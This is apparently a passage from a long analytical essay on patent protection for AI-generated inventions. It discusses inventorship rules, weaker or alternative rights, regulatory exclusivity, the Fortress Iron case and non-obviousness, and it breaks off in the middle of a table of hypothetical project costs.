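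None of these writers wants to refuse patents in order to slow research. Helman expects the supply of inventions to hold up under weaker protection, and Kop wants the rules that produce the most innovation. Evidence that refusing patents would deprive the public of many useful inventions would therefore weaken their case by their own standards.

Once drugs are an exception, it is harder to say which other inventions should be refused patents. The can coating is an easy case, because it cost almost nothing to find or test. The battery material is harder, because a machine might find it in an afternoon, but a firm might then need several years and a new factory to produce it at a reasonable price. If manufacturing is the hard part, rivals will struggle to copy the material and the firm may not need a patent. But if the hard part is proving that the material is safe and lasts ten years, rivals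 can wait for the results and then make it themselves.

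## The case for a different kind of protection

An ordinary patent would protect both the can coating and the battery material for 20 years, and refusing patents would leave both with nothing. Some lawyers and economists have looked for something in between, and others would reward firms for something other than the idea. Under any of these schemes, applicants will describe an invention in whatever way earns the better right. The schemes also have to contend with lobbying and with TRIPS, the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property, which limits how weak a member country's patents can be.

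### How much protection is enough

*AI-Generated Inventions* describes a "mega invention", a machine together with all it invents. Such an invention has one large fixed cost and many cheap outputs. Suppose a machine costs $50 million to build and finds 1,000 ideas worth selling. The machine pays for itself if each idea earns $50,000 more than it cost to develop. If the machine finds only ten ideas, each has to earn $5 million more than it cost to develop.

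Let *F* be the cost of the machine, *p* what an idea earns while protected, and *d* what the idea costs to develop. Protection is sufficient if *p* is at least *d* for every idea the public would want developed and the surpluses, *p* − *d*, add up to at least *F*.

A patent on every output gives the owner of a more productive machine a larger reward, but it can be too large. If a machine that cost $50 million produced 1,000 ideas, each with a surplus of $1 million, its owner would collect $1 billion. Beyond some point the machine produces inventions of almost no value, and each further patent helps the owner mainly by enlarging its portfolio. Only the owner knows where that point lies, and it differs from machine to machine, so a legislature cannot simply write it into a statute.

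A machine that produces more ideas can spread *F* over more of them, but it does not reduce *d*, such as the $70 million of trials in the drug example. The model therefore supports cutting protection for ideas that need little testing and keeping it for ideas that need a lot, which is close to the exception for drugs that de Rassenfosse now favours. This argument needs one correction, because some machines will find nothing worth selling and investors cannot tell in advance which ones. A successful machine therefore has to earn more than its own cost, or no one will risk building one.

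### Filing without an inventor

The lawyers at Sterne Kessler worry about patents that nobody can correct, because a court can add an omitted human inventor to a patent but not an AI system. They want Congress to replace "individual" in the Patent Act's definition of an inventor with "inventive entity", drop the inventor's oath and let the owner of an invention apply for the patent. A firm whose AI agents had designed a molecule, given only the name of a disease, could then file as a chemist's employer does.

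Owner filing gives people who conceived nothing no reason to exaggerate their part in an invention. A narrower fix, which would bar defendants from attacking a patent on the ground that an AI system helped conceive the invention, would tempt them to exaggerate.

Because owner filing treats every invention alike, applicants would gain nothing by relabeling theirs. The patents would last 20 years, so they would not conflict with TRIPS, and Congress would need to pass only a few amendments. The economic result would be the same as Abbott's, though, with the packaging company getting a 20-year patent on a coating that cost $500 to find.

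Congress would also have to decide who owns the rights. Today ownership starts with a human inventor, who usually assigns it to an employer. Dornis (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence and Innovation*, would give the rights to whoever has the power to decide how the AI system is used, so a drug company that rents a system from a cloud provider would own the molecules it finds. The provider would earn its share by charging for access. If the provider owned the molecules, it would have to monitor its customers, who would have a reason to hide good molecules.

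Picht and Thouvenin (2023), in *AI and IP*, reach a similar conclusion in a different way. They work on a University of Zurich project that consulted companies, patent offices and economists. They would let an application name the AI system as inventor alongside the person or company that claims the patent. Until the law changes, they would accept a human "proxy inventor" who openly declares that role. They think the rules for dividing ownership among several contributors need much more research.

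### Weaker patents

The simplest way to shrink a windfall is to shorten the patent. If the packaging company's patent lasted five years instead of 20, its rivals could use the recipe 15 years sooner. Another way is to make the owner license the patent to everyone on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. The packaging company would then earn a royalty on its rivals' cans but could not stop them from using the recipe. Somebody would have to set a fair royalty, which lawyers have found hard in other industries. Compulsory licences also work badly for drugs, because a small royalty does not make rivals share the cost of the trials.

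*AI-Generated Inventions* also mentions fees that rise with the size of the owner's portfolio, or with each further invention from the same machine. If the thousandth application costs $40,000, the owner will file only if the patent is worth at least that much to it. The fee therefore makes use of the owner's private knowledge of what its inventions are worth. A fee based on portfolio size also spares examiners from having to decide which patents came from machines, though firms might spread their patents among subsidiaries to avoid the higher fees.

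A shorter term or a compulsory licence that applies only to AI-generated inventions works only if examiners can recognise those inventions. A firm whose agents designed a molecule could ask a chemist to replace part of it and then name her as the inventor. Something similar happened after the US patent office began giving business-method applications an extra review in 2000, which it called a "second pair of eyes". John Allison and Starling Hunter later showed that applicants had started writing their applications to escape it.

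Those applicants were avoiding only some extra scrutiny, and a firm would try much harder to avoid the wrong label if it meant losing 15 years of exclusive sales. But an applicant could escape the business-method category by changing the wording, whereas research by AI agents usually leaves logs that a court can order a firm to produce. Relabelling would therefore be risky for a patent valuable enough to end up in court and fairly safe for the rest. Helman's sliding scale, under which protection falls as the machine's contribution grows, would require a finer version of the same judgement.

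TRIPS requires patents to last at least 20 years from filing, so a five-year patent would probably breach it. The treaty also forbids discrimination by field of technology. An AI system can invent in any field, so a rule that covered all AI-generated inventions would probably comply. A rule that gave drugs 20 years and packaging five would be harder to defend. However, in a dispute over Canadian drug patents, a WTO panel held in 2000 that countries may make genuine exceptions for problems that arise only in certain product areas. A different clause limits compulsory licences by requiring governments to consider each one on its individual merits.

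Lobbying may matter as much as the treaty. Congress would have to pass a law to treat AI-generated inventions differently in the United States, and the firms that expected to own the patents would have far more at stake than any member of the public. Other industries would then ask for their own special terms. *AI-Generated Inventions* predicts that the resulting law might have little to do with what economic theory recommends, and concludes that separate rules for AI inventions are unlikely to help.

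Wang also agrees with Abbott that the law should not steer firms between human and machine researchers. Suppose a company can develop a vaccine by hiring pharmacologists for $10 million or by using an AI system for $4 million. If the AI system's vaccine gets a shorter patent worth $8 million less, the company will hire the pharmacologists, and society will spend $6 million more on research for the same vaccine. AI regulation can also push firms towards human researchers by adding compliance costs, and Wang would rely on that kind of regulation to balance the system instead of rewriting patent law.

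Neutrality is a good rule only if the company's costs reflect what everyone else gains or loses from its choice. A firm that trains young chemists, for example, benefits their later employers too. Döttling, Emery and Zhao (2026), in *Intellectual Property Protection for AI-Generated Output*, model how intellectual property affects firms' use of AI and human skill. They find that once AI is cheap enough, intellectual property protection can lose its purpose or become a subsidy for human skill, depending partly on how much society values that skill in innovation. Some of their results depend on consumers preferring human-made work, which is plausible for novels but much less so for can coatings. If the aim is to keep training chemists, paying for the training seems more direct than shortening patents on machine-made vaccines.

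### Letting applicants choose

A patent office can avoid deciding which inventions came from machines if owners have a reason to sort the inventions themselves. *AI-Generated Inventions* outlines such a scheme, mainly to cope with the number of applications. The US office faced a similar problem in the 1990s, when DNA sequencing became easier and firms applied for patents on large numbers of gene fragments. It estimated that one examiner would need more than 90 years to get through them.

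Under the scheme, an owner could ask the office to certify that a machine reliably produces new and non-obvious inventions. The office would then presume that the machine's later inventions were patentable and grant patents on them without a full examination. It would recheck the machine at intervals, examine some of its inventions at random and repeat the certification after any major change to the algorithm. In return, patents granted this way would be weaker, with a shorter term or a duty to license on fair terms. The owner could still send any invention through ordinary examination to get an ordinary patent.

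Suppose the certified route costs $2,000 and gives eight years of protection immediately, while the ordinary route costs $30,000, takes two years and gives protection until 20 years after filing. A phone component earns an extra $20,000 a year while rivals cannot copy it, and is out of date after five years. After fees, its owner makes $98,000 by the certified route but only $30,000 by the ordinary one, which protects the component for just three of the five years. A drug reaches the market ten years after filing and then earns an extra $50 million a year while protected. Its owner makes nothing by the certified route, because the patent expires before the drug goes on sale, and about $500 million by the ordinary one. Owners will therefore choose the certified route for the component and the ordinary one for the drug.

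Nobody gains by relabelling an invention, because the ordinary route is open to all of them. The treaty problem is also smaller, since no owner has to accept less than 20 years, though the article warns that the weaker patents would need careful drafting to comply. Lobbying could still spoil the scheme. If firms persuaded Congress to raise the certified term from eight years to 18, they would get fast, cheap patents and give up almost nothing. Their portfolios would grow faster than they do now, and the article already expects certification to encourage that growth.

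The scheme is better at limiting the number of minor patents than at limiting windfalls. Owners will send their most profitable inventions through the ordinary route, including any that were quick to find and cheap to test. Certification might also go out of date quickly. An invention that only one machine could have made last year may be obvious this year if every firm in the field has a similar machine.

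### A new right outside patent law

Dornis would reserve ordinary patents for inventions with human inventors and create a lesser right for what he calls "emergent inventions", which an AI system makes without human inventive input. Like Abbott, he thinks the builders of AI systems need some protection for the output, but he expects each invention to cost less than a human one, so he considers a full patent excessive.

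Dornis bases his proposal on the utility model, a short, cheap right that Germany, China, Japan and several other countries already offer for lesser inventions. The office would register an emergent invention without checking whether it was new or non-obvious. An owner who sued would have to prove both in court, whereas courts presume that ordinary US patents are valid. Novelty and non-obviousness would therefore be examined only in the few cases that were litigated. By the figures Dornis cites, fewer than 2 per cent of US patents have ever led to litigation. The right might last less than ten years, with the length depending on the product, and the owner might be able to claim only damages, not an order to stop the infringement.

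He also suggests that a firm that made the same invention independently could go on using it. This is probably the most useful part of the proposal for ideas that take little effort to produce. If five packaging companies with similar AI systems all find the coating, all five can use it, and the right stops only a company that copied. A firm would then gain much less by rushing to file first. But independent invention would be hard to prove, because the register would publish the recipe and a rival would have to show that neither its engineers nor its AI system had read it.

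The right looks too weak for drugs. Trials could use up the whole term, and damages alone might not keep copies off the market. Dornis would allow longer terms for some products, but lawmakers would then have to list the products, and every industry will want its own included. Someone could also abuse unexamined rights by using an AI system to register thousands of weak ones, and small firms might pay to settle claims that would have failed in court.

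A new right has a legal advantage over patents because it may escape the 20-year minimum term that TRIPS sets for them. The European Union's special right in databases has so far survived challenges under the treaty. However, firms would claim a human inventor for their valuable machine-made inventions, and might credit a machine with minor human-made ones to get a quick registration.

Picht and Thouvenin advise against any new right for now. They know of no study showing that firms lack sufficient incentives, and they argue that none of the new intellectual property rights of the past 50 years has been a real success, citing in particular the database right and the right in computer chip layouts. They also expect that a separate, weaker right for AI output would encourage applicants to hide how they made their inventions.

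Picht and Thouvenin would reconsider their position if powerful AI systems began to swamp markets with good inventions that clearly lacked a human contribution. A limited right for technical inventions, with balanced access for other firms, might then be better than full patents. AI systems have become much more productive since they wrote in 2023. But they also thought that better ways of telling human inventions from machine-made ones would remove some of their doubts, and examiners still rely largely on what applicants tell them. Picht and Thouvenin want applicants to disclose more about the AI system's part, and *AI-Generated Inventions* recommends the same as a step that patent offices could take now. However, applicants are unlikely to be honest about this while doing so can lose them the patent.

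### Paying for the testing

If testing is the cost that needs repaying, the law can reward testing directly, as it already does for drugs. A company that wants to sell a new drug must give the regulator the results of its trials. A company that wants to sell a copy normally does not repeat those trials. It shows that its product matches the original and relies on the original company's results. For a set period, regulatory exclusivity stops the regulator from approving a copy based on those results, whether or not anyone has a patent and whether a person or a machine found the molecule.

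In the United States, a drug with a new active ingredient generally gets five years of protection, and a biological medicine, such as an antibody, gets 12. In the EU, rivals cannot rely on the trial data for eight years and cannot sell copies for two years after that, with a possible eleventh year. A new EU law keeps the eight years but gives only one automatic year of market protection, which companies can extend, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU medicine rules promise access boost but raise industry tensions* (2026). El Español's *La UE cierra su mayor reforma farmacéutica en 20 años* (2026) puts the maximum total protection at 11 years. Most of the new provisions apply from December 2028, according to EPTRI's *New EU Pharmaceutical Legislation adopted* (2026).

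The drug in the earlier example cost $70 million to test and earns $55 on each box while its maker has no competition. The firm has to sell about 1.3 million boxes to recover the testing cost. That is roughly 255,000 boxes a year over five years, but only 106,000 a year over 12. Real firms have to sell more, because they must also cover interest and the drugs that fail. Five years may therefore be too short for a drug with few patients. But exclusivity starts when the regulator approves the drug, so long trials do not use it up as they use up a patent's term.

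A rival may still run its own trials on the same molecule, but it would have to spend another $70 million to enter a market it would then share, so few rivals will try when trials are expensive. More will enter when trials are cheap, but the first firm will also have had less to recover. The strength of the protection therefore adjusts, at least roughly, to the cost of testing, unlike a fixed patent term.

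Exclusivity also reduces the risk of relabelling, because firms gain nothing by hiding a machine's role. TRIPS requires countries to protect certain drug-trial data from unfair commercial use but sets no minimum number of years. Lobbying is a bigger problem. In 2023 the European Commission proposed cutting data protection from eight years to six, drug companies opposed the cut, and the final law kept eight.

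The main limit of exclusivity is that it needs a regulator who can withhold approval. The battery material may need years of testing, but a rival can usually sell a copy without asking anyone's permission. A government could instead offer a prize, say $200 million for a battery that still works after ten years of use, and let anyone make the winning design. Or it could promise to buy a large number of the batteries at a set price, which would pay for the factory as well as the tests. In both cases taxpayers bear the cost, and the design can be free for everyone to use. But officials must choose the goal and the price in advance, and may choose badly, whereas patents leave that choice to firms and their customers. Purchases make most sense where exclusive sales bring in too little, as with a new antibiotic that doctors hold in reserve.

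*AI-Generated Inventions* ends with a more radical possibility. If AI systems became so good that every promising molecule was already public knowledge, and only the testing still needed a reward, the government could auction the exclusive right to test and sell each molecule, much as it auctions radio frequencies. The article only sketches this idea, but an auction would give much of the windfall to the public, because firms would bid up to what they expected to earn beyond the cost of the trials. However, a company might buy a molecule just to stop it from competing with a drug it already sells, so the right would have to lapse if the winner did not start trials by a set date.

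## Which machine-made inventions would get patents in practice

Under the present American rule, a firm whose AI agents designed a molecule should get no patent. But the firm can name one of its chemists as the inventor, and the patent office will presume that she was. If the firm ever sues someone over the patent, whether it survives will depend on what the court learns about who made the invention. Most arguments about patents on AI-generated inventions assume instead that the rule, whatever it is, works as written. To be patented, an invention must also be non-obvious, whoever made it. That test excludes few machine-made inventions today, but it could one day exclude most of them.

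### What the patent office checks

*Inventorship in AI-Assisted Inventions* (Shchetynin, Usta and Khan, 2026) points out that applicants in most countries have no legal duty to explain how they made an invention. The people they name count as the inventors unless somebody proves otherwise. The European Patent Office checks that an application names a human being, but not whether that person made the invention.

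An engineer whose employer leaves her name off a patent can go to court, which helps keep patents accurate about who invented what. An AI system cannot sue, so this check is missing when no human conceived the invention.

Competitors are the other check, but the grounds on which they can challenge a patent depend on the country. In the United States, a firm accused of infringing a patent can argue that it names the wrong inventors. In Britain, only someone with a better claim to the patent can seek to revoke it because it went to the wrong person. At the European Patent Office, opponents can argue that an invention was obvious but not that the named inventor is false. Naming an employee as the inventor of something a machine invented is therefore much safer in Europe than in the United States, at least once the office has granted the patent.

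American inventors also sign a declaration that they believe they are the original inventors, and a knowingly false declaration is a crime. This probably deters some outright lies, but it does little to deter a chemist who asks an AI system for two hundred molecules, picks the one that looks easiest to make and sincerely thinks she invented it.

### The missing co-inventor

The risk to American patent owners grew in April 2026, when the Federal Circuit decided *Fortress Iron v. Digger Specialties*, a case that did not involve AI. Fortress sells outdoor railings, and its owner and an employee developed ready-made panels of vertical cable. Two men at a Chinese company that handled quality control, Alfonso Lin and Hua-Ping Huang, suggested changes to the mechanism that tightens the cables. Fortress's two patents named only its own people. When Fortress sued its rival Digger Specialties, Digger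 learned about Lin and Huang, and Fortress agreed that both were co-inventors.

American law usually lets an owner correct this kind of mistake. Under section 256 of the Patent Act, the patent office can correct the list of inventors if all the inventors and owners apply together. A court can also order the correction, but only after all "parties concerned" have been given notice and a hearing. Fortress found Lin and added him through the patent office. Huang had left his employer years earlier without leaving a forwarding address, so Fortress asked the court to add him in his absence.

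Fortress argued that Huang was not a party concerned because he had no financial stake in the patents. His employer had owned his rights under Chinese law and had transferred them to Fortress. The judges held that an omitted co-inventor is always a party concerned, whatever his financial stake, so no court could add Huang without notifying him. They also rejected the argument that naming at least one true inventor is enough. As Alston & Bird's *Patent Case Summaries* (2026) explains, the court read several parts of the Patent Act together to require that a patent list every inventor. Both patents omitted Huang and nobody could correct them, so they were invalid.

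In May 2026, Fortress Iron's *Petition for Panel Rehearing and Rehearing En Banc* (2026) reported that the company had since found Huang through a renewed search and had asked the patent office to add his name, which the office had not yet done. The petition also warned that the ruling gave every co-inventor a "de facto kill switch", because an engineer who had signed away all her rights and joined a competitor could destroy her old employer's patent by refusing to be named. That may exaggerate the ruling, since the judges decided only that Huang had to have notice and a chance to speak.

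### A defence for firms accused of copying

Suppose a drug company sues a rival for patent infringement, and the rival obtains records showing that AI agents conceived the molecule with no human help. The company cannot save the patent under Section 256 because, unlike Fortress, it has no missing human inventor to look for and add in place of the chemist named on it. Crowell & Moring's *Who Invented That?* (2026), an alert from an American law firm, therefore advises companies accused of infringement to ask how the patent's owner used AI.

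Sterne Kessler's *When AI Is the Inventor, the Patent Problem Starts Before Filing* describes the kind of case where this defence should work best. An automated laboratory proposes experiments, runs them and learns from the results until it finds a mutation that makes an enzyme twenty times more active. A person presses "start" and reads the answer. The firm could name that person as the inventor and would probably get a patent, but the laboratory's logs would show that nobody had thought of the mutation beforehand.

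Cases where a person and an AI system both contributed are harder. If a chemist and an AI system each contributed part of a molecule, a defendant might argue that the AI system was a joint inventor. Volpe Koenig's *If AI Can Be Rightfully Named as a Joint Inventor* observes that accepting this argument would make the patent invalid, because it would omit an inventor whom the law does not allow it to name. The patent office avoids the problem by treating AI as a tool, but its guidance does not bind judges.

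A defendant could also look for a human inventor whom the patent omits. IPWatchdog's *The Real Danger of AI Developers Becoming Unwanted Co-Inventors* (2025) discusses whether somebody who trained and fine-tuned a model to design drugs could be an unnamed co-inventor of a molecule that a customer later finds with it. The developer would then co-own the patent. If this theory succeeded, a company might have to trace every engineer who had worked on the model, much as Fortress had to trace Huang. It seems unlikely to succeed often, because an inventor must have conceived the particular solution, and the developer would usually never have heard of the molecule or even the disease.

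No court appears to have ruled yet on whether a patent that names a human inventor is invalid because an AI system conceived the invention. The question was still open in November 2026, according to the Taiwanese report on Nixon Peabody's alert. Shchetynin and colleagues think companies, universities and patent offices should run an organised experiment to produce test cases.

Lawyers who expect the defence to succeed are extrapolating from the railing case. Given *Thaler v. Vidal* and *Fortress Iron*, it is fairly easy to conclude that a patent with no human inventor is invalid. It is much less clear when a judge would find that an invention had none. Somebody at the company will usually have read the machine's proposal, understood it and chosen it over others before anyone made the molecule, and a sympathetic court might call that conception.

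### Proving who thought of it

A defendant needs clear and convincing evidence to overturn an American patent. IPWatchdog's *Correcting the Uncorrectable* (2026) argues that this protects many owners with poor records, because a record that doesn't show who conceived an invention can't prove that the named inventor did not.

Better records do not necessarily help the owner either. A prompt shows what problem an engineer wanted to solve, and the AI system's answer shows that the machine produced a design, but neither shows that anyone at the firm had the idea. If an engineer chose among several designs, the best evidence that she understood the invention is her explanation of why one would work and the others would not. But companies tend to keep the chosen design and throw away the rejected ones, where that explanation would be recorded.

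The defence therefore works best against the most automated firms. A robotic laboratory records nearly everything it does, while a chemist who talks through a problem with a chatbot may leave few traces of which ideas were hers. The laboratory's owner has some reason to keep fewer logs, although a court can punish a firm for destroying them once it expects a lawsuit. Poor records also cost money outside court. IPWatchdog notes that a company licensing out a patent may have to show a wary buyer who invented what, and the presumption in the owner's favour does not help there.

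A cheaper precaution, which Crowell & Moring recommend, is to make sure each patent claim reflects a human contribution. If a drug company's chemist alters the AI agents' molecule so that it lasts longer in the body, the company can claim only her version. That narrow claim may be almost as valuable as a broad one, because a rival that wants to rely on the company's clinical trials has to sell the molecule the company tested. The rival could copy the agents' original molecule, but it would have to run its own trials.

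This precaution works less well if the machine's molecule needs no improvement. A firm could ask its chemists to make a pointless change, but the change might make the drug worse, and the firm would have to repeat any tests it had already run on the original. As AI systems get better at anticipating problems such as liver breakdown, chemists will have fewer useful changes to make.

### How uncertain protection changes a firm's choice

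If firms can sometimes get protection for a machine's work, the human-inventor rule changes their odds of getting a patent more than it excludes a fixed set of inventions. In a model by Döttling, Emery and Zhao, a firm that invests in an innovation chooses how much to rely on AI and how much on human skill. The authority that grants protection sees only a noisy signal of how much human skill the firm used, so it sometimes protects work that relied heavily on AI and sometimes refuses to protect work that people did.

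An example with invented numbers shows how the signal affects the firm, though its arithmetic is much cruder than the paper's model. A product earns $100 million if the law protects it and $30 million if rivals can copy it. Inventing it would cost $60 million with human researchers or $40 million with an AI system. Without protection, the firm would lose money either way, so it needs some chance of a patent.

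| Cost of using AI | Chance of protection if people / AI invent it | Expected profit using people | Expected profit using AI | The firm's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $40 million | 90% / 20% | $33 million | $4 million | People |
| $40 million | 90% / 70% | $33 million | $39 million | AI |
| $5 million | 90% / 20% | $33 million | $39 million | AI |
| $5 million | 100% / 0% | $40 million | $25 million | People |

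In the first row, a firm using human researchers has a 90 per cent chance of $100 million and a 10 per cent chance of $30 million, which averages $93 million, and it pays $60 million. With AI, the average is $44 million and the cost is $40 million. The firm hires people even though they cost $20 million more. Döttling and colleagues describe this result as intellectual property killing the use of AI.

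In this example, the firm chooses people whenever

(*h* − *a*) × (*V* − *U*) > *C* − *c*,

where *h* and *a* are the chances of protection for human and AI work, *V* and *U* are what the product earns with and without protection, and *C* and *c* are the costs of using people and AI. In the first row, the left side is 0.7 × $70 million, or $49 million, and the right side is $20 million. In the second row, the authority is worse at recognising machine-made work. The left side falls to $14 million, and the firm uses AI.

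In the third row, the authority is as strict as in the first, but AI costs only $5 million. Using AI instead of people saves the firm $55 million, which is more than the better odds of a patent are worth. The firm would go ahead even without a patent, since it would earn $30 million and spend $5 million, so patents are no longer needed to get the product invented. Protection can still act as a subsidy for human skill. In the last row, the authority makes no mistakes, and the firm spends an extra $55 million on people to be sure of a patent. The public gains only if it values human involvement in research at more than $55 million, before counting the higher prices that patents bring.

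*AI, Innovation, and the Fight Over Intellectual Property* (2026), a research summary from Purdue's Daniels School of Business, suggests that the answer differs between patents and copyright. For inventions, unlike novels or songs, quality probably matters more than who was involved. The summary concludes that firms may need patents less as AI improves, and that the patent system might become obsolete.

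That conclusion depends on invention being the main expense. Suppose the product in the third row also needs $40 million of testing, whether AI or people invent it, and the firm must commit the money before it knows whether its patent will hold up. The firm would then lose an average of $1 million using AI or $7 million using people, so it drops the product. It would have made $55 million using AI with a patent that was sure to hold up. For drugs, then, cheaper AI does not remove the need for protection, and doubts over who invented the molecule can stop firms from running trials.

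The American system resembles the second row for most products and the first for the most valuable ones. When the patent office grants a patent, its main evidence of human input is the name on the form, which hardly separates human work from machine work. The evidence gets better if the patent ends up in court. A maker of phone components can mostly ignore that risk, while a drug company with a billion-dollar product has to plan for it.

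Some of the noise may be impossible to remove, even if applicants are honest. *Stochastic, Dynamic, Fluid Autonomy in Agentic AI* (2025) objects that proposals for dividing credit in creative work assume the human's contribution can be separated from the machine's. If an engineer and an AI system revise a design together for three weeks, each may have built on the other's suggestions so many times that neither logs nor honest testimony could show whose idea it was.

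### When the ordinary researcher has a machine

The non-obviousness test does not depend on who had the idea. An examiner asks whether the invention would have been obvious to a hypothetical person of ordinary skill, who knows all the relevant prior art but has no special talent. The result can change a great deal depending on what tools this person is assumed to have.

Abbott took up this problem in a 2019 article, *Everything Is Obvious*. He argued that once researchers in a field routinely use AI, the law should assume the ordinary person uses it too. When inventing machines become the standard way of doing research in the field, the test should be what would be obvious to such a machine. As the machines improve, fewer inventions would pass, until almost none did. This is consistent with his support for patents on AI-generated inventions. He would accept applications whether the inventor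 was a human or a machine, then ask whether the invention was beyond what a standard machine could do.

Under Abbott's standard, the packaging company from the earlier example would probably lose its patent on the can coating, because the recipe would be obvious if its four rivals could each get it from an ordinary AI system for $500. That outcome is close to what critics of machine-made patents want, and nobody has to work out whether a human or a machine conceived the coating.

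Courts would still need a way to determine what would be obvious to a machine. Abbott suggested asking whether a standard machine could reproduce the invention. An examiner might describe the problem to a widely used AI system 100 times and count how often it suggests the coating. The coating would look obvious if it came up 60 times, but not if it never did. A battery material that turns up three times in 100 is harder to judge, particularly if the other 97 suggestions look just as good until somebody tests them.

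The test would also have to avoid hindsight. A model trained after the filing date may have the patent application in its training data. Even an older model will do better if the examiner, who already knows the answer, hints at it by asking about coatings that use less resin instead of ways to make cheaper cans. The office would need to keep old models running, and the parties would argue about which model was ordinary in 2026 and how much computing an ordinary firm would have paid for.

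American case law does not yet treat an invention as obvious because a routine machine search could find it. In 1985 the Federal Circuit described the person of ordinary skill as somebody who follows conventional wisdom and does not set out to innovate, whether by insight or by patient and expensive research. The Supreme Court loosened the test in *KSR v. Teleflex* (2007), allowing that a combination might be obvious because it was obvious to try, but it had in mind a small number of identified options with predictable results. The neural network that found halicin picked it from a library of about 6,000 compounds. Nobody could have predicted from the prior art that it would kill resistant bacteria, so the discovery was probably not obvious under the existing test, even though such searches have since become routine.

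Dan Burk, a law professor at the University of California, Irvine, doubted that AI would transform patent law. In *AI Patents and the Self-Assembling Machine* (2021), he argued that many predictions misunderstood both the technology and the law. The ordinary person is a legal construct rather than a description of the people who do the research, and courts have long adjusted it as tools improved. On this view, judges can treat AI much as they treated earlier laboratory automation.

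Burk's argument about the technology is out of date, because he was writing about systems that recognised patterns, and AI agents now plan and run experiments. His legal point is stronger. Judges can give the person of ordinary skill better tools without replacing her with a machine, and the change may be gradual. But it is not clear that gradual change would lead to a different result, because a chemist of ordinary skill who has an excellent AI system will find most of what the system finds.

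Whichever view prevails, development costs do not count in the non-obviousness test. If every drug company's AI system would propose the same molecule for a disease, the molecule would be unpatentable under Abbott's standard, even if the trials cost $70 million. It may then go untested unless its developer can rely on regulatory exclusivity. A higher bar therefore suits the can coating much better than a drug.

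### Prior art from every field and from machines

AI can also make patents harder to get by enlarging what the ordinary person has read. American examiners may combine documents to show that an invention was obvious, but only if the documents come from the inventor's own field or are reasonably relevant to her problem. This limit reflects how people work. A packaging engineer does not normally read about dental cement, but an AI system can search the literature on both in the same minute.

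If the ordinary researcher uses such a system, the limit becomes hard to defend. The effect could be large, because a field with 1,000 documents has about 500,000 possible pairs, while a literature of 100,000 documents has about 5 billion. An examiner may find the two halves of almost any invention among those pairs. Examiners also have to explain why somebody would have combined the two halves, and inventions that really were surprising would have to rely mostly on that requirement for protection.

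Machines can also write prior art. In 2016 the artist and engineer Alexander Reben started All Prior Art, a project that used software to recombine the text of existing patents and published the results to stop people from patenting obvious ideas. Most of its output was close to nonsense. Current AI systems could do this much better. A company that wanted to stop its rivals from patenting new coatings could publish a million plausible recipes overnight.

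Such a publication blocks a later patent if it discloses the same invention and a skilled reader could make the invention from the description. Under American law, a document that specifically names a compound can block a later patent on that compound even if it gives no use for it, provided a chemist could have made it. So a drug company might find that its best molecule had already appeared in a published list of hundreds of thousands. The company could still seek a patent on using the molecule to treat a particular disease, but that is usually a weaker right, because rivals can sell the molecule for other uses.

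The requirement that a reader could make the invention limits which patents mass publication can block, especially for materials. In *Scaling Deep Learning for Materials Discovery* (2023), Amil Merchant and colleagues at Google DeepMind predicted 2.2 million new crystal structures and released about 380,000 of the most stable ones. A chemist who reads that a crystal should be stable may not know how to make it. But if she has an AI system that can work out a synthesis, the prediction may be enough to meet the requirement. Better AI therefore makes the same machine-written publication stronger prior art.

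Better AI can make inventions more obvious, but it can also broaden the patents that are still granted. A patent must describe the invention well enough for a skilled person to make and use it. If that person can use AI to fill in missing steps, an applicant can write less and perhaps claim more. For example, an applicant might claim a whole family of molecules after making only a few, which American courts have recently been reluctant to allow.

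The US patent office asked the public about most of these problems in April 2024. It asked whether a publication needs a human author to count as prior art, and whether the volume of machine-written publications could become an unfair barrier. It also asked whether the "person" of ordinary skill must be human, and whether limits on relevant fields still make sense when AI can search all of them. The comment period closed that July. The November 2025 guidance covers inventorship but not these questions, so applicants still depend on case law that predates current AI.

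In the meantime, better searching alone may make patents harder to get. In October 2025 the office started a pilot in which an AI tool searches the prior art and sends the applicant a list of up to ten close documents before an examiner takes up the case. If the tool finds a forgotten paper on dental cement, the examiner can use it only if the current rules treat it as relevant. But the tool will also find forgotten papers on can coatings, which the rules already treat as relevant.

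### How many inventions each rule would exclude

Nobody has measured how many patents already cover inventions that an AI system conceived, and the presumption in favour of named inventors makes them hard to count. A rough calculation suggests that few of them are cancelled under the human-inventor rule. Suppose American firms obtain 1,000 patents on such inventions and name an employee as the inventor on each. If these patents are like others, fewer than 2 per cent, or 20 patents, will be litigated. If defendants can prove in half of those cases that no human conceived the invention, courts will cancel fewer than ten of the 1,000 patents under the rule.

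The ten would not be typical. Firms go to court over patents that are worth the legal fees, and makers of generic drugs routinely challenge the patents on profitable medicines. The rule therefore threatens drug patents the most, although the case for protection is strongest for drugs. It does almost nothing about the thousands of minor patents on coatings and components that critics most want to prevent.

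The rule also leaves some inventions unpatented because firms never apply. An honest firm may decide not to file, and a cautious one may follow Nixon Peabody's suggestion and consider secrecy instead. Both will be more common among firms with fully automated laboratories, which have the clearest records and the fewest chemists who could plausibly claim the idea. For now, scientists still modify many machine-made ideas, and a scientist who does so can usually claim the result.

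The non-obviousness test applies to all 1,000 applications before the office grants anything, so a change in it would affect many more inventions. Under present case law, the test probably rejects few machine-made inventions that would have passed if a person had made them. Under Abbott's standard, the number rejected would depend on how much the firms' AI systems have in common. If 700 of the 1,000 were inventions that any competent firm's AI system would have found, all 700 would fail, and most of the remaining patents would belong to firms with better machines or data than everyone else.

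Abbott's standard would also apply to human inventors. An engineer who spent two years working out the can coating by hand would lose her patent if an ordinary AI system could have given her rivals the same recipe for $500 on the day she filed.

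## Whether patents would raise investment in automated research

A patent leads to more research only if it changes what a firm decides to do. Some projects, like the can coating, would go ahead without a patent, and others would lose money even with one. Any effect on investment comes from projects that are worth funding only with a patent. Their number depends on what firms still have to pay for once ideas cost little to produce.

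### When a patent changes the decision

Suppose a firm is considering a single project. The idea costs *c*, and turning it into a product costs *D*. The project succeeds with probability *p*. A successful product then earns *V* if the firm has exclusive rights to it, or *v* if rivals can copy it. Without a patent, the firm goes ahead if *pv* is at least *c* + *D*. With a patent, it goes ahead if *pV* is at least *c* + *D*. So the patent changes the decision only if

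*pv* < *c* + *D* ≤ *pV*.

The table applies this rule to two hypothetical projects, a drug and an algorithm for planning delivery routes, first with an expensive idea and then with a cheap one. Amounts are in millions of dollars.

| | Drug, expensive idea | Drug, cheap idea | Algorithm, expensive idea | Algorithm, cheap idea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the idea (*c*) | 5 | 0.1 | 2 | 0.05 |
| Development cost (*D*) | 400 | 400 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
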